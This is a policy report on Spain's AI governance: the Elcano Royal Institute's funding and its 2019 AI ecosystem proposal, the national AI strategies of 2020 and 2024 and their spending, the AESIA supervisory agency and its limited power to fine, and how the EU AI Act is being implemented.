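# The Elcano Royal Institute on Spain's AI strategy, supervisory agency and regulatory sandbox

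## The Elcano Royal Institute, the EU AI Act and Spain's AI institutions

The Elcano Royal Institute (Real Instituto Elcano) is a think tank in Madrid that studies international affairs and Spain's place in them. Since 2019 its researchers have also written about how Spain should organise its AI policy and why problems arise when authorities apply EU digital rules. The Spanish government produced its first national AI strategy, the Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (ENIA), in 2020 and a second in 2024. It also created a supervisory agency, AESIA, in A Coruña and ran a pilot regulatory sandbox, a controlled programme in which companies develop or test AI systems under a regulator's guidance. The agency and the sandbox both help implement the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets requirements for AI systems according to the risk of their use and leaves much of the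 enforcement to national authorities.

### Who governs and funds the institute

The statutes that the Real Instituto Elcano (2022) registered in September 2022 define it as a private, non-profit cultural foundation. Part of its purpose is to produce ideas that help politicians and the heads of companies and public institutions make decisions. Its highest governing body is a board of trustees, with King Felipe VI as honorary president. The statutes reserve seats on the board for four ministries, former prime ministers, former chairs of the institute and any organisation that commits to regular payments on terms the board sets.

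Ministers and technology companies both have seats on the board. The Real Instituto Elcano's annual report, *Memoria 2025* (2026), lists the members as of 1 June 2026, including the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, culture and economy and four former prime ministers. Amazon, IBM, Telefónica and the Spanish defence and technology groups Indra and Oesía also have seats, as do banks, energy companies and the mayor of Madrid. The main opposition party proposes a trustee too. Two ministers attended the December 2024 meeting in person, which dealt with Indra's entry among other matters, according to The Diplomat's *Cuerpo y Urtasun asisten a la reunión anual del Patronato* (2024).

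The ministry that matters most for AI policy, which now oversees AESIA, has no trustee at Elcano, though its predecessor did. In the 2022 statutes, one of the four reserved seats belonged to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, which was still in charge of the sandbox in November 2023, when the trade news site ESMARTCITY (2023) reported the cabinet's approval of the sandbox decree. Digital policy has since moved to a ministry of its own, while Elcano Royal Institute's *Board of Trustees* shows the seat with the economy ministry.

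The board of trustees approves the yearly action plan, the budget and the accounts, and it appoints and dismisses the director. Every organisation on the board, public or private, also belongs to the executive committee, which proposes strategy and monitors the budget. The statutes do not list approving individual papers among the powers of either body, and they commit the foundation to objectivity and independence.

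Elcano's money comes mostly from companies. It took in €5.65 million in 2025 and spent €5.92 million. Corporate trustees supplied €3.90 million, or 69% of the income, and institutional trustees €0.75 million, or 13%. The rest came from research projects and two lower tiers of corporate partners. Elcano puts its total funding at 77% private and 23% public. The largest grant on its list of ministry grants for 2025 is €220,000 from the economy ministry, and the list shows nothing from the digital ministry. Apple, Netflix and Amazon Web Services are among its *Collaborating Partners*, one of the lower tiers, which means that Amazon supports the institute twice.

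Corporate interest deserves more attention than government control because Elcano gets more than two thirds of its income from its corporate trustees and only about 4% from its largest ministry grant. Elcano texts recommend that companies help design AI policy from the start and that regulators avoid burdening them. Both recommendations suit several of the trustees, which is a reason to check the advice against what happened but not evidence that a trustee shaped it.

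### The Elcano texts on AI policy

Four publications bear on Spain's AI policy or on the EU rules behind it.

- Arteaga and Ortega (2019), in *Hacia un ecosistema español de Inteligencia Artificial*, an Elcano Policy Paper of June 2019, asked how Spain should organise its AI policy and who should take part. Félix Arteaga and Andrés Ortega wrote it while the government was still preparing its first strategy, and they drew on a group of academics, officials and company representatives that Elcano had brought together. Their answer was an "AI ecosystem", a standing network of government, companies, researchers and civil society.
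- Real Instituto Elcano's *Políticas principales de digitalización durante la presidencia española* (2023) is a set of workshop conclusions of 28 November 2023, without named authors. Elcano issued it jointly with two industry associations, DIGITALEUROPE and Adigital, after seminars in May and June of that year. The question was what European industry needed from the AI Act and from the Data Act, a parallel law on data sharing. This is the one text of the four that discusses Spain's sandbox, and it holds the sandbox up as an example for other member states, more than sixteen months before the ministry selected any systems to take part. It does not mention AESIA, although the government had approved the agency's statute that August.
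- Arnal (2024), in *La Inteligencia Artificial en riesgo en la Unión Europea*, asked whether EU law itself or the way authorities apply it holds back AI in Europe. Judith Arnal, a senior researcher at the institute, blamed the application. The piece is an ARI, Elcano's series of short analyses, and appeared on 5 November 2024. Most of its evidence concerns the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.
- Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* is an analysis from around the turn of 2025–26, to judge by the measures it expects in early 2026. Its question is whether the AI Act covers malicious uses of AI well enough for other countries to copy it. The answer is largely no: of nine kinds of malicious use, it finds only state surveillance and oppression extensively covered.

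### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act regulates uses of AI more than the technology itself. It bans a few uses and sets special requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. A further group requires only disclosure, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine or that an image is synthetic. General-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, have separate rules.

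The EU AI Act bans social scoring, some predictive policing, certain kinds of biometric identification and categorisation, and techniques that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. In *Risk without borders*, the Elcano Royal Institute criticised the Act for omitting two serious abuses: sexual images of real people made without their consent, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. That criticism is now out of date, because EU legislators added both in July 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Providers may not market a system intended to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. Using a system to produce it is also illegal.

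One of the two ways a system can become high-risk is by its field of use, under Annex III of the Act. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary of the 2026 changes by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among these fields. Software that ranks job applicants is a typical example. A provider can avoid this classification if the system poses no significant risk of harm, but must document that assessment and register the system in an EU database.

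An AI system is also high-risk under Annex I if it serves as a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates and that needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under the Omnibus, a function that only assists the user, improves performance or adds convenience no longer makes a system a safety component. Providers of systems that qualify as high-risk by either route must manage risks, keep the systems secure against attack and make human oversight possible, among other duties.

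Each member state had to adopt rules on penalties and name its competent authorities by 2 August 2025. These authorities include market surveillance authorities, which check AI systems in use or on sale and can order corrections or impose penalties. Several governments missed the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that Italy and Ireland had established their authorities by the time the Omnibus appeared, but several other states had yet to appoint authorities for certain AI systems.

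Spain set up its AI supervisory agency, AESIA, early but was late with the law. AESIA belongs to the digital ministry through the State Secretariat for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence, and its stated aim is the safe and ethical use of AI (AESIA, *Información Institucional*). The draft organic law that names the national authorities and sets the penalties regime reached Congress only after the cabinet approved it on 26 May 2026 (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026), almost ten months after the EU deadline.

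The European Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence, with exceptions, over AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group provides both the model and the system. The Omnibus also puts the Commission in charge of supervising AI embedded in very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission, rather than national agencies, is therefore the main supervisor of much of what the public knows as AI, including chatbots from the companies that train the underlying models.

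Article 57 requires each member state to ensure that its authorities set up at least one national AI regulatory sandbox. Member states may set one up jointly or join an existing one. The 2024 text set a deadline of 2 August 2026, which has since been moved to 2 August 2027. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox, with priority access for smaller companies. If a sandbox project involves personal data, data protection authorities must help supervise that part of it.

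The dates below are those in European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes the 2026 amendments into account.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models; deadline for naming national authorities and adopting penalties |
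| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules and measures to support innovation; enforcement begins for the rules already applicable |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material; certain older systems that generate synthetic content must meet the transparency rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Each member state has at least one sandbox in operation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
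| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The high-risk rules were delayed the most. The Annex III rules, due on 2 August 2026, were postponed by sixteen months, and the Annex I rules by a year. In the recitals of the Omnibus, legislators gave two main reasons for the delays. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and so were the national governance and assessment arrangements, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

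As of December 2026, the AI Act's prohibitions are in force, but a Spanish company that sells hiring software has another year before it must meet the high-risk requirements. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2025) chose the companies in Spain's sandbox for their high-risk systems, so they were practising for requirements that are not yet binding.

### Chronology, 2019–2026

The state gazette, BOE, and the Ministerio de Hacienda both give the dates of AESIA's statute in official records titled *Real Decreto 729/2023, de 22 de agosto* (2023). La Moncloa's *AESIA* (2024), a government slide deck, covers the agency's public presentation and the 2024 strategy. *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), a briefing by the consultancy LLYC, covers the first strategy. ESMARTCITY (2022) covered the sandbox's launch, and the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) covered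 its closing event.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Elcano publishes its proposal for a Spanish AI ecosystem | Arteaga and Ortega |
| December 2020 | The government presents ENIA | LLYC |
| 28 December 2021 | The budget law for 2022 authorises the government to promote a law creating AESIA | BOE |
| June 2022 | Spain and the European Commission present the sandbox pilot | ESMARTCITY |
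| 1 July 2023 | Spain begins its six-month presidency of the EU Council | Real Instituto Elcano |
| 22 August 2023 | The government approves AESIA's statute | BOE |
| 3 September 2023 | The statute enters into force | Ministerio de Hacienda |
| November 2023 | The cabinet approves the sandbox decree | ESMARTCITY |
| May 2024 | The cabinet approves the 2024 strategy | La Moncloa |
| June 2024 | The government presents AESIA in A Coruña | La Moncloa |
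| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force | European Commission |
| 3 April 2025 | The ministry provisionally selects 12 systems for the sandbox | Ministerio para la Transformación Digital |
| 26 May 2026 | The cabinet sends the draft organic law to Congress | Ministerio para la Transformación Digital |
| 12 June 2026 | The ministry holds the sandbox's closing event | Ministerio para la Transformación Digital |
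| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the Digital Omnibus on AI | Official Journal of the European Union |

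## Elcano's 2019 proposal and the national AI strategies of 2020 and 2024

The European Commission had asked member states to finish their national AI strategies by the summer of 2019. In June of that year, a group of ministries was preparing Spain's, and the science ministry had already presented a separate strategy for AI research in March. Arteaga and Ortega left the content of the national strategy to the government and proposed a network to help develop and sustain it.

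### The argument for an AI ecosystem

Arteaga and Ortega compare AI to electricity in the Second Industrial Revolution because whether a country has it affects prosperity, welfare and equality throughout society. They also argue for acting quickly, since digital markets tend to reward the first company with a disruptive advantage, which can then push its competitors out for a time.

According to the 2019 proposal, Spain had strong work on algorithms, competitive niche research centres and good telecommunications networks. It was short of large datasets and computing power, and little of its research reached products or public services. Above all, it had no model for coordinating its experts and companies. Responsibility for AI within central government was too fragmented, and Spain had little tradition of cooperation among ministries, among companies or between the two.

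Their main complaint was about how Spanish governments write strategies. Officials draft the text among themselves, and companies see it only after the ministries have finalised it, when outsiders can change little beyond its form. As a result, the priorities of government, companies and researchers never converge, which makes later work harder to coordinate.

From this they conclude that a strategy is "national" only if the AI ecosystem, and not just the government, takes part in designing, carrying out, evaluating and revising it.

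The complaint about closed drafts does not by itself justify a standing network that shares in decisions. If outsiders see drafts too late, an early and open consultation would fix that. The coordination problem is a better reason for a network, because the need to coordinate continues after the government publishes the text and the consultation ends. The evidence is also thin in places, because the paper appeals to experience with strategies in other fields but names none of them.

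Some of the people the authors consulted had a stake in the paper's conclusions. The acknowledgements list staff of Telefónica, IBM, Microsoft and Banco Santander, though the authors take sole responsibility for the text.

### What the 2019 paper proposed

Arteaga and Ortega wanted reliable information first. Existing assessments mixed real capabilities with fictitious ones, and people claimed without sound data that thousands of companies were using AI. They called for a map of Spanish AI and a public index updated every year. ONTSI, the state observatory for telecommunications and the information society, could produce both.

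Under the proposal, a high commissioner or similar figure would lead the ecosystem, with political drive from the prime minister's office and perhaps a new digital ministry. A council of public and private authorities and civil society representatives would adopt general guidelines and action plans. An autonomous technical agency would manage the work. It could be a new AI arm of CDTI, the state body that funds industrial innovation, or CDTI itself with more capacity. The proposal also included pilot projects so that participants could learn by trial and error.

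These bodies fit awkwardly with the rest of the design. The paper places a commissioner, two councils and an agency above a network in which decisions follow no fixed channel and can bypass blocked members. It gives no rule for settling disagreements, such as one between a ministry and the companies.

The first step would be a research hub modelled on the Vector Institute in Toronto. Companies would provide enough money to bring together a critical mass of senior researchers and give them better pay and more stable careers. Public money would direct part of the work towards public services. The authors thought Spain had come too late to compete in the "first wave" of AI, so the hub would have a narrow aim. They advised Spain to apply AI in sectors where it had an advantage and to back industrial platforms that use AI instead of building a generic platform.

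The ten closing recommendations add calls for a broad political consensus, or even a state pact, along with a multi-year budget and a way of evaluating results. They also narrow the ecosystem's founding membership to the government, business and academic actors most involved in digitalisation, with others able to join later as they became interested. According to the chapter on governance, however, a council without civil society could not count as inclusive, so an ecosystem founded on these terms could fail to be inclusive at the start.

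### ENIA and the 2024 strategy

Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez presented ENIA on 2 December 2020. According to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez presents National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2020), it had 30 measures along six lines:

- scientific research, technological development and innovation
- digital skills and talent
- data platforms and computing infrastructure
- AI in companies' value chains
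- AI in public administration and national missions
- an ethical and legal framework

The measures included support for companies that adopt AI, an innovation laboratory for public services, a national quality seal and a Digital Rights Charter.

By 2024 the government thought it needed a stronger and faster version of its strategy because of large AI models and the growth in computing power. The 2024 strategy has three axes, divided into eight "levers". The first axis builds capacity through supercomputing, sustainable data storage, language models and talent. The second promotes adoption in the public sector and in private companies, especially small ones, and adds cybersecurity. The third has a single lever, which develops the functions of AESIA.

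The government committed to developing ALIA, a family of open language models. Spanish and Spain's co-official languages would make up more than 20% of the training data, compared with the usual share of less than 5% in large models. The government also committed to expanding the Barcelona supercomputer MareNostrum 5 beyond 450 petaflops and opening 20% of supercomputing capacity to industry by the end of 2025.

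### How much of the proposal Spain adopted

The government adopted Elcano's vocabulary more readily than its proposals for governance. The introduction to Gobierno de España's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2020) calls for consolidating and expanding the "Spanish AI ecosystem", meaning the research, economic and industrial assets that Spain should bring together. Elcano had used the term for a network whose members would share in decisions. Sánchez's prologue also addresses the complaint about closed drafts by presenting the strategy as a flexible framework open to companies, citizens and other administrations. These similarities don't prove that Elcano influenced the strategy, since the European Commission and a German think tank already favoured an ecosystem approach, according to the 2019 paper.

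Two later documents show what the government did with these ideas. The Spanish government's own progress report, *Informe sobre los avances en la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, dates from May 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, based its country note, *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, on a 2024 survey and interviews. The table compares the main proposals with the actions these documents record.

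| 2019 proposal | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders take part from the design stage | Invited contributions to ENIA; consulted industry and academia on the 2024 strategy | In part |
| Map and public annual index of Spanish AI | Funded an index of the gap between AI in Spanish and in English; tracked programmes with internal indicators | In part |
| High commissioner backed by the prime minister's office | Gave the lead to the State Secretariat, inside a ministry | Not adopted |
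| Possibly a digital ministry | Created one in November 2023 | Adopted |
| Public-private council that adopts guidelines | Set up a council of experts that gives advice | In part |
| Technical agency to manage the ecosystem | Ran programmes through existing bodies | Not adopted |
| Research hub started with company money | Funded research networks and university-company chairs, largely with EU money | In part |
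| AI applied in chosen sectors | Funded projects in health, farming and energy; added general language models in 2024 | Adopted in 2020, in part in 2024 |
| Multi-year budget | Used temporary EU funds spread over several years | In part |
| Ecosystem evaluates and revises the strategy | Kept evaluation inside government, with help from the expert council | In part |

The expert council shows most clearly where the government stopped short of Elcano's proposal. The Advisory Council on AI, set up in July 2020, gives independent recommendations and helps monitor policy. The State Secretariat coordinates the 2024 strategy and chairs the interministerial commission that follows its progress. Outsiders can therefore give their views earlier than Elcano feared, but officials still decide. The government has a good reason to leave decisions to officials, since many of the companies that would sit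 on a decision-making council also apply for the grants. Arteaga and Ortega do not address that conflict of interest.

Individual projects came closer to the ecosystem. For its "AI missions", the government required consortia led by a large company, with a public research body and at least five small or medium-sized firms. It funded five consortia, with 78 participating organisations, in fields such as personalised medicine and the energy transition. University chairs in AI needed private co-financing and a plan to continue after public funding ended. Before designing the chairs, the government asked who was interested and received 133 replies, according to Gobierno de España. Companies and universities had a chance to influence these programmes before the call for applications, the kind of early access that the 2019 paper proposed.

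The 2024 strategy departs from Elcano's advice on sectors. ALIA is general infrastructure, much like the generic platform that Elcano had warned against, though that warning came more than three years before ChatGPT. The departure costs little, since the strategy assigns about €10 million to the language data, the models and their evaluation. Its spending on supercomputers, by contrast, addresses a weakness that Elcano had identified.

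The government also gave AESIA the job of organising a dialogue between scientists, industry and civil society, a task Elcano had intended for the ecosystem. The agency is therefore responsible for bringing together the companies it supervises and their critics.

### The money promised and the money spent

Arteaga and Ortega based their spending target on France's. President Macron had pledged €1,500 million over five years, or €300 million a year, and they put France's GDP at twice Spain's. A proportional target for Spain would be €150 million a year. They asked for about €200 million a year in combined public and private money, to be reached within three to five years. They did not expect the government to announce any funding, because Spanish strategies seldom included cost estimates.

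They were wrong about this. La Moncloa announced €600 million of public money for 2021–2023, or €200 million a year, plus a contribution from Next Tech, a public-private venture fund. On paper, the government would reach Elcano's target immediately, even without counting private investment. The money came from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, which did not exist in June 2019.

The recovery plan itself contained a smaller sum. Its AI component, Gobierno de España's *Componente 16*, lists a total of €500 million: €299.6 million for 2021, €113.8 million for 2022 and €86.6 million for 2023.

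Awards ran behind the plan's schedule, which set out €413 million for 2021 and 2022 alone. The items that Gobierno de España marked as awarded in May 2023 add up to about €178 million, and a further €66.6 million for language technology was partly awarded. The actual gap may be wider, because the progress report also counts money from other parts of the recovery plan.

In April 2024 the government put "budget execution" in AI at €600 million, the amount it had first announced. More than half of that, €317 million, went to a single item in the 2024 strategy, which combined regional technology networks known as RETECH with innovation procurement by the national cybersecurity institute. A year earlier the government had estimated that only €125 million of RETECH's €260 million was directly related to AI. The OECD puts the budget lower, at €500 million for 2021–2025, of which €390 million had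 reached beneficiaries by the 2024 update. The other €110 million moved into the new strategy. The OECD's €390 million is the better measure of delivery because it counts money that arrived, although it does not show what the recipients achieved with it.

The trade news site CASADOMO (2024) reported a much larger headline figure for the 2024 strategy, €1,500 million for 2024 and 2025 on top of the €600 million. Up to €650 million of the funding listed in the strategy is for Kit Digital and Kit Consulting, which help small firms with digitalisation in general, and another €400 million is for Next Tech. The OECD notes that the two kits cover AI among other technologies and that the AI share is hard to isolate. The AI measures it lists from the strategy total €120 million for the two years, excluding a €150 million scholarship programme that also covers other digital skills.

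| Sum | Amount (€ million) | Period | Average per year (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French pledge | 1,500 | Five years | 300 |
| Elcano's target for Spain, public and private | – | Within three to five years | about 200 |
| ENIA as announced | 600 | 2021–2023 | 200 |
| ENIA budget according to the OECD | 500 | 2021–2025 | 100 |
| ENIA money that had reached beneficiaries | 390 | 2021 to May 2024 | about 115 |
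| 2024 strategy, headline | 1,500 | 2024–2025 | 750 |
| 2024 strategy, AI measures listed by the OECD | 120 | 2024–2025 | 60 |

The €390 million paid out and the €120 million planned add up to about €100 million a year for 2021–2025, half of Elcano's target. These figures exclude private investment, which could have supplied the other half. They show that neither headline figure is a good guide to public spending on AI.

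Spain's court of auditors, the Tribunal de Cuentas, found that a much smaller share of a related budget was spent. Its *Informe de Fiscalización del Programa 467G* (2024) covers a national programme for digital research and administration from 2015 to 2022. The bodies in charge spent 43% of the initial budget. The State Secretariat and its predecessors spent only 21% of theirs, mainly because they made few of the loans they had budgeted for. The auditors also found no precise, measurable objectives for the programme.

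This was not an audit of ENIA, whose recovery money ran through other programmes, and most of the years it covered predate the strategy. One budget line for AI innovation, €15 million a year in 2021 and 2022, shows full execution, but this records only the transfer to the public agency Red.es, not what Red.es did with the money. The finding still matters for ENIA because the same State Secretariat leads the strategy. Tribunal de Cuentas' *Informe de fiscalización de los procedimientos de gestión* (2026) is closer to an audit of ENIA's own funds. It examines how Red.es, the agency responsible for ENIA's largest company grants, managed recovery money up to the end of 2024.

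The funding is also temporary, so it does not resolve the authors' worry about stable budgets. The government set aside €300 million from the EU's regional development fund to keep the AI projects going after the recovery fund ends. The projects share that money with a scheme for start-ups that work on language models.

### Arteaga's 2022 complaint and the government's reply

In January 2022, Arteaga returned to the weaknesses of Spanish strategies in *Estrategia de Seguridad Nacional 2021*, a comment on the government's new National Security Strategy (Arteaga, 2022). The comment did not discuss ENIA. He wrote that official Spain suffered from "strategic inflation", in which ministries and departments kept producing strategies without the means to coordinate their contents or ensure that anyone applied them. In his view, they did the easy part, drafting and approval, and neglected monitoring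 and evaluation.

His example was a space agency, which the security strategy proposed but the recovery plan did not include, so nobody could tell which policy it served or who would run it. He added that the security strategy had no funds of its own and that none of the strategies he knew had adequate measurable targets. He did credit the security strategy for its annual progress reports, which other policies lacked.

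The complaint about the number of strategies applies to AI policy. Between 2019 and 2024 the government produced an AI research strategy, ENIA, the 2024 strategy, and separate plans for language technology and green algorithms. But Arteaga accepts revisions when circumstances justify them, and the arrival of generative AI surely justified one.

Arteaga's complaint about funding does not apply to ENIA, which had money from the start. His complaint about coordination is harder to judge. The interministerial commission that monitors the 2024 strategy was still new when the government published the strategy, more than three years after ENIA. The OECD reports that Spanish authorities started to set indicators systematically for each initiative only "in recent years", which suggests that Arteaga had a point when he wrote.

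The 2024 strategy is better on targets. It sets a deadline for nearly every initiative and a sum of money for many of them. Some targets are easy to check, such as the 450 petaflops or a language dataset of at least four billion words. Others are hardly targets, such as "AESIA operational", the milestone shared by all three AESIA initiatives. Most of the targets measure what the government builds or funds, not whether companies become more productive or public services improve. The last deadline passed in mid-2026. The government also promised to give the cabinet a status report every year but did not promise to publish it, which falls short of the public index that Elcano wanted.

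The government's best response to the criticism that it neglected follow-up is the list of awards in its 2023 progress report. Besides the AI missions, the report lists €105 million in grants to 217 companies that were bringing AI into their production processes. Small and medium-sized firms made up 69% of these companies, and just over half of the proposals came from outside the technology sector. The government had also committed €22 million to Spain's first quantum computer and €7.5 million to language technology in Catalan, Basque, Galician and Valencian.

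That is more than drafting and approval, and it answers the charge that nobody applied the strategy. It is a weaker answer on evaluation, because the government judged its own progress "enormous" at the halfway point based on budgets, calls and beneficiaries, when many of the projects had yet to produce results. The report also refers to 20 measures, although the government announced 30 in 2020, and does not explain the difference.

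## AESIA, the supervisory agency in A Coruña

AESIA is primarily a supervisor, which means it checks whether companies and public bodies follow the rules and acts against those that do not. Its statute also allows it to help carry out AI programmes and manage funds. The technical agency that Arteaga and Ortega proposed in 2019 would have run programmes but had no role in policing anyone's systems.

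### How the agency came about

The 2022 budget law authorised the agency, and a law on start-ups provided for it in December 2022. Its statute, BOE's *Real Decreto 729/2023* (2023), followed in August 2023. The AI Act was still a proposal then, but the cabinet used an urgent procedure so that Spain would be ready for the duties it expected the Act to impose.

Sixteen cities applied to host the agency, under a scheme to spread state bodies around the country. The cabinet chose A Coruña on 5 December 2022. One recorded reason is that the city met the criterion of providing a suitable building and equipment, having offered La Terraza, in the Méndez Núñez gardens. AESIA worked from temporary premises from February 2025 and had moved into La Terraza by September 2026, when Código Cero's *A AESIA recibe na Coruña a delegacións de Polonia e Lituania* (2026) covered a visit there.

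The agency started late. The statute required the governing council to hold its first meeting and appoint a director by early December 2023. The director general was not appointed until June 2024, the month AESIA began its activities, according to Teinteresa's *España constituye el Consejo Asesor Internacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024). The first employees arrived that summer.

### In what sense it was the first

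La Moncloa's May 2026 slide deck, *Buen uso y gobernanza de la IA*, calls Spain the first European country to have an AI supervision agency. That is fair if it means Spain was the first to set up a separate agency for the purpose. AESIA's statute entered into force eleven months before the AI Act did.

Ireland and Germany are ahead of Spain in giving their authorities a legal role under the Act. Ireland designated its authorities in July 2025, and Germany passed a law in July 2026 that names authorities and sets penalties, according to *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a dossier that the Spanish parliament's documentation service compiled on the draft organic law of the same name. Spain's designations are still in that draft. In summer 2026, Ireland's penalties were also still in a bill, and Italy's government was still working on a decree about its authorities'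 powers.

### Powers, governing council and staff

The statute lists twelve powers, with supervision and penalties eleventh. Most of the others involve support or promotion, such as test environments, training, public-private collaboration and a voluntary certification scheme meant to avoid over-regulation. The order of the list has no legal effect, but it shows how broad a role the government intended. Health authorities keep their powers over medicines and medical devices, and the labour inspectorate keeps its powers over working conditions.

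The State Secretary for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence is also AESIA's president and chairs its nine-member governing council. The other members are the director, four officials from the parent ministry, one each from the finance and industry ministries, and one outside expert whom two advisory bodies jointly propose. The minister appoints all eight. The president breaks ties and proposes the director, whom the council appoints and can dismiss. The director runs the agency under guidelines from the ministry.

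The official who leads Spain's AI strategy also presides over AESIA, which supervises AI. Although AESIA's statute provides for "technical independence", this dual role is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires national authorities to exercise their powers independently.

The government proposes to fix this in the draft organic law, published as Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The government would have to propose rules within six months of the law taking effect that free AESIA from outside instructions and give its directors fixed terms, with limited grounds for dismissal. The preamble describes the six months as a deadline for the change itself, but the binding text only requires the government to start the process by then. AESIA would also supervise AI systems intended to influence elections, but only after its new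 status takes effect. The delay is a sensible precaution while a member of the government's team chairs the agency.

Ignasi Belda was the first director general. Alberto Gago held the post by September 2026, according to Economía Digital's *El director de la Aesia* (2026). AESIA (2025) counted around 30 staff in its August 2025 review and gave no budget figure. Under the statute, the parent ministry pays the agency's costs until a law approves a separate budget.

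### Whether AESIA can impose fines

El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) reports that AESIA has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025. This claim has some basis. The AI Act's penalty provisions began to apply that month, and €35 million is the Act's fixed ceiling for prohibited practices, with a higher limit for companies with very large turnovers. AESIA's statute also gives it the task of imposing penalties under EU law, and the agency lists this task among its functions.

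The legal texts nevertheless support the opposite conclusion. The AI Act sets maximum fines and general principles but leaves the rest to national law. In Spain, only a norm with the rank of law can define infringements, grade the penalties and assign the power to impose them, as the government acknowledges in the preamble to the draft organic law. AESIA's statute is a royal decree, which ranks below a law. The 2022 start-up law has the necessary rank, but it provided for an agency and could not have defined breaches of an EU regulation adopted eighteen months later.

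AESIA also lacks the necessary designation as a market surveillance authority. In August 2025, when its power to fine supposedly began, the agency wrote that it "will be designated" as one. The draft organic law would make that designation.

AESIA cannot fine anyone under the AI Act until parliament passes the law. Its power to order a company to correct a system is also doubtful until then, because the Act gives that power to market surveillance authorities. The Spanish constitution forbids retroactive penalties, so a company that used a prohibited system in 2025 and stopped before the law took effect would escape a Spanish fine.

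### The draft organic law

The cabinet approved a first draft on 11 March 2025 and sent a bill to Congress more than fourteen months later. Congress set 30 June 2026 as the deadline for amendments. In August the bill was with the committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation. Three of its provisions have organic rank, so the final vote on the whole text requires an absolute majority of Congress.

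The bill divides supervision by the field in which a company or public body uses AI. The table leaves out some exceptions.

| Authority | Main areas under the draft organic law |
|---|---|
| AESIA | Bans on manipulation, exploiting vulnerable people, social scoring, and emotion recognition at work or in education; high-risk systems in employment, education, critical infrastructure and most essential services; transparency rules |
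| Data protection agency (AEPD) and its regional counterparts | Bans on scraping faces for recognition databases and on inferring sensitive traits from biometric data; most other biometric systems; migration and border control |
| General Council of the Judiciary | Bans on predicting crime from profiling alone and on most live biometric identification by police; high-risk systems for the police and courts |
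| Bank of Spain | Credit scoring by the financial institutions it supervises |
| CNMV, the securities regulator | Credit scoring by the firms it supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Existing product safety authorities | High-risk AI in regulated products, except radio equipment, which goes to AESIA |

AESIA would also be Spain's single point of contact with the EU and the default authority for anything the law does not assign. The bill reached Congress before the EU added its bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, so if the text stays as it is, AESIA will enforce those bans by default until the cabinet names another authority.

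A product safety authority that lacks the staff, money or equipment to supervise AI could notify AESIA, which would then have to take over its work. That is a lot to ask of an agency that had about 30 employees in 2025, especially as it would be responsible for hiring, education and critical infrastructure from the start.

The bill sorts infringements into three classes:

- **Very serious:** the use of prohibited practices, and a provider's failure to report a serious incident.
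- **Serious:** most breaches of the requirements for high-risk systems, the more important transparency failures, and misleading the authorities.
- **Minor:** limited and easily corrected failures, such as an incomplete answer to a request for information.

A company that admits responsibility would get 25% off its fine, and one that pays before the decision would get another 25%, for a total of half. Public bodies would face no fines, only a formal finding, a warning and an order to put things right. The AI Act permits that exemption, but the exemption leaves the authorities with less leverage over the state's own uses of AI. The government does propose an inventory of AI systems used in state administrative procedures, which the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital listed among the bill's main measures.

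### Enforcement so far

The only enforcement activity in AESIA's August 2025 review is monitoring the Spanish market for possible prohibited systems, and the agency has not penalized anyone. Much of the rest of the review concerns advice and outreach: more than a hundred events, a mailbox for questions from the public and companies, and participation in about twenty EU working groups. In September 2026, AESIA hosted civil servants from Poland and Lithuania as part of an EU project to improve how all three countries apply the AI Act.

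The data protection agency has gone further, using powers it already has. In September 2026 it warned a company about a planned AI tool for screening CVs (AEPD, *La Agencia recuerda las garantías para utilizar IA en el análisis*, 2026). Two weeks later it warned two town councils about video surveillance projects with AI functions (AEPD, 2026). The draft organic law gives AESIA responsibility for AI used in hiring, among other fields, but for now a Spanish employer has more reason to worry about the data protection agency than about AESIA.

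### Arnal's argument about implementation

Arnal's 2024 analysis for Elcano, which also appeared in a journal version in March 2025, offers one way to judge these arrangements. It concludes that the way authorities apply the rules holds back innovation more than the rules themselves. After Brexit, the UK kept essentially the same data protection text as the EU, but it let Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, train AI on users' public posts. Meta's plans stalled in the EU, where up to 46 data protection authorities could read the text differently.

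The first premise holds for 2024, when the two texts still matched on the points that mattered for Meta. The second needs qualifying, because the UK chose not to block Meta's plans but did not rule that Meta was right. Meta paused the plans in both places in June 2024 and resumed them in the UK that September. The British regulator said that it had not approved the training and that Meta had to ensure it was lawful.

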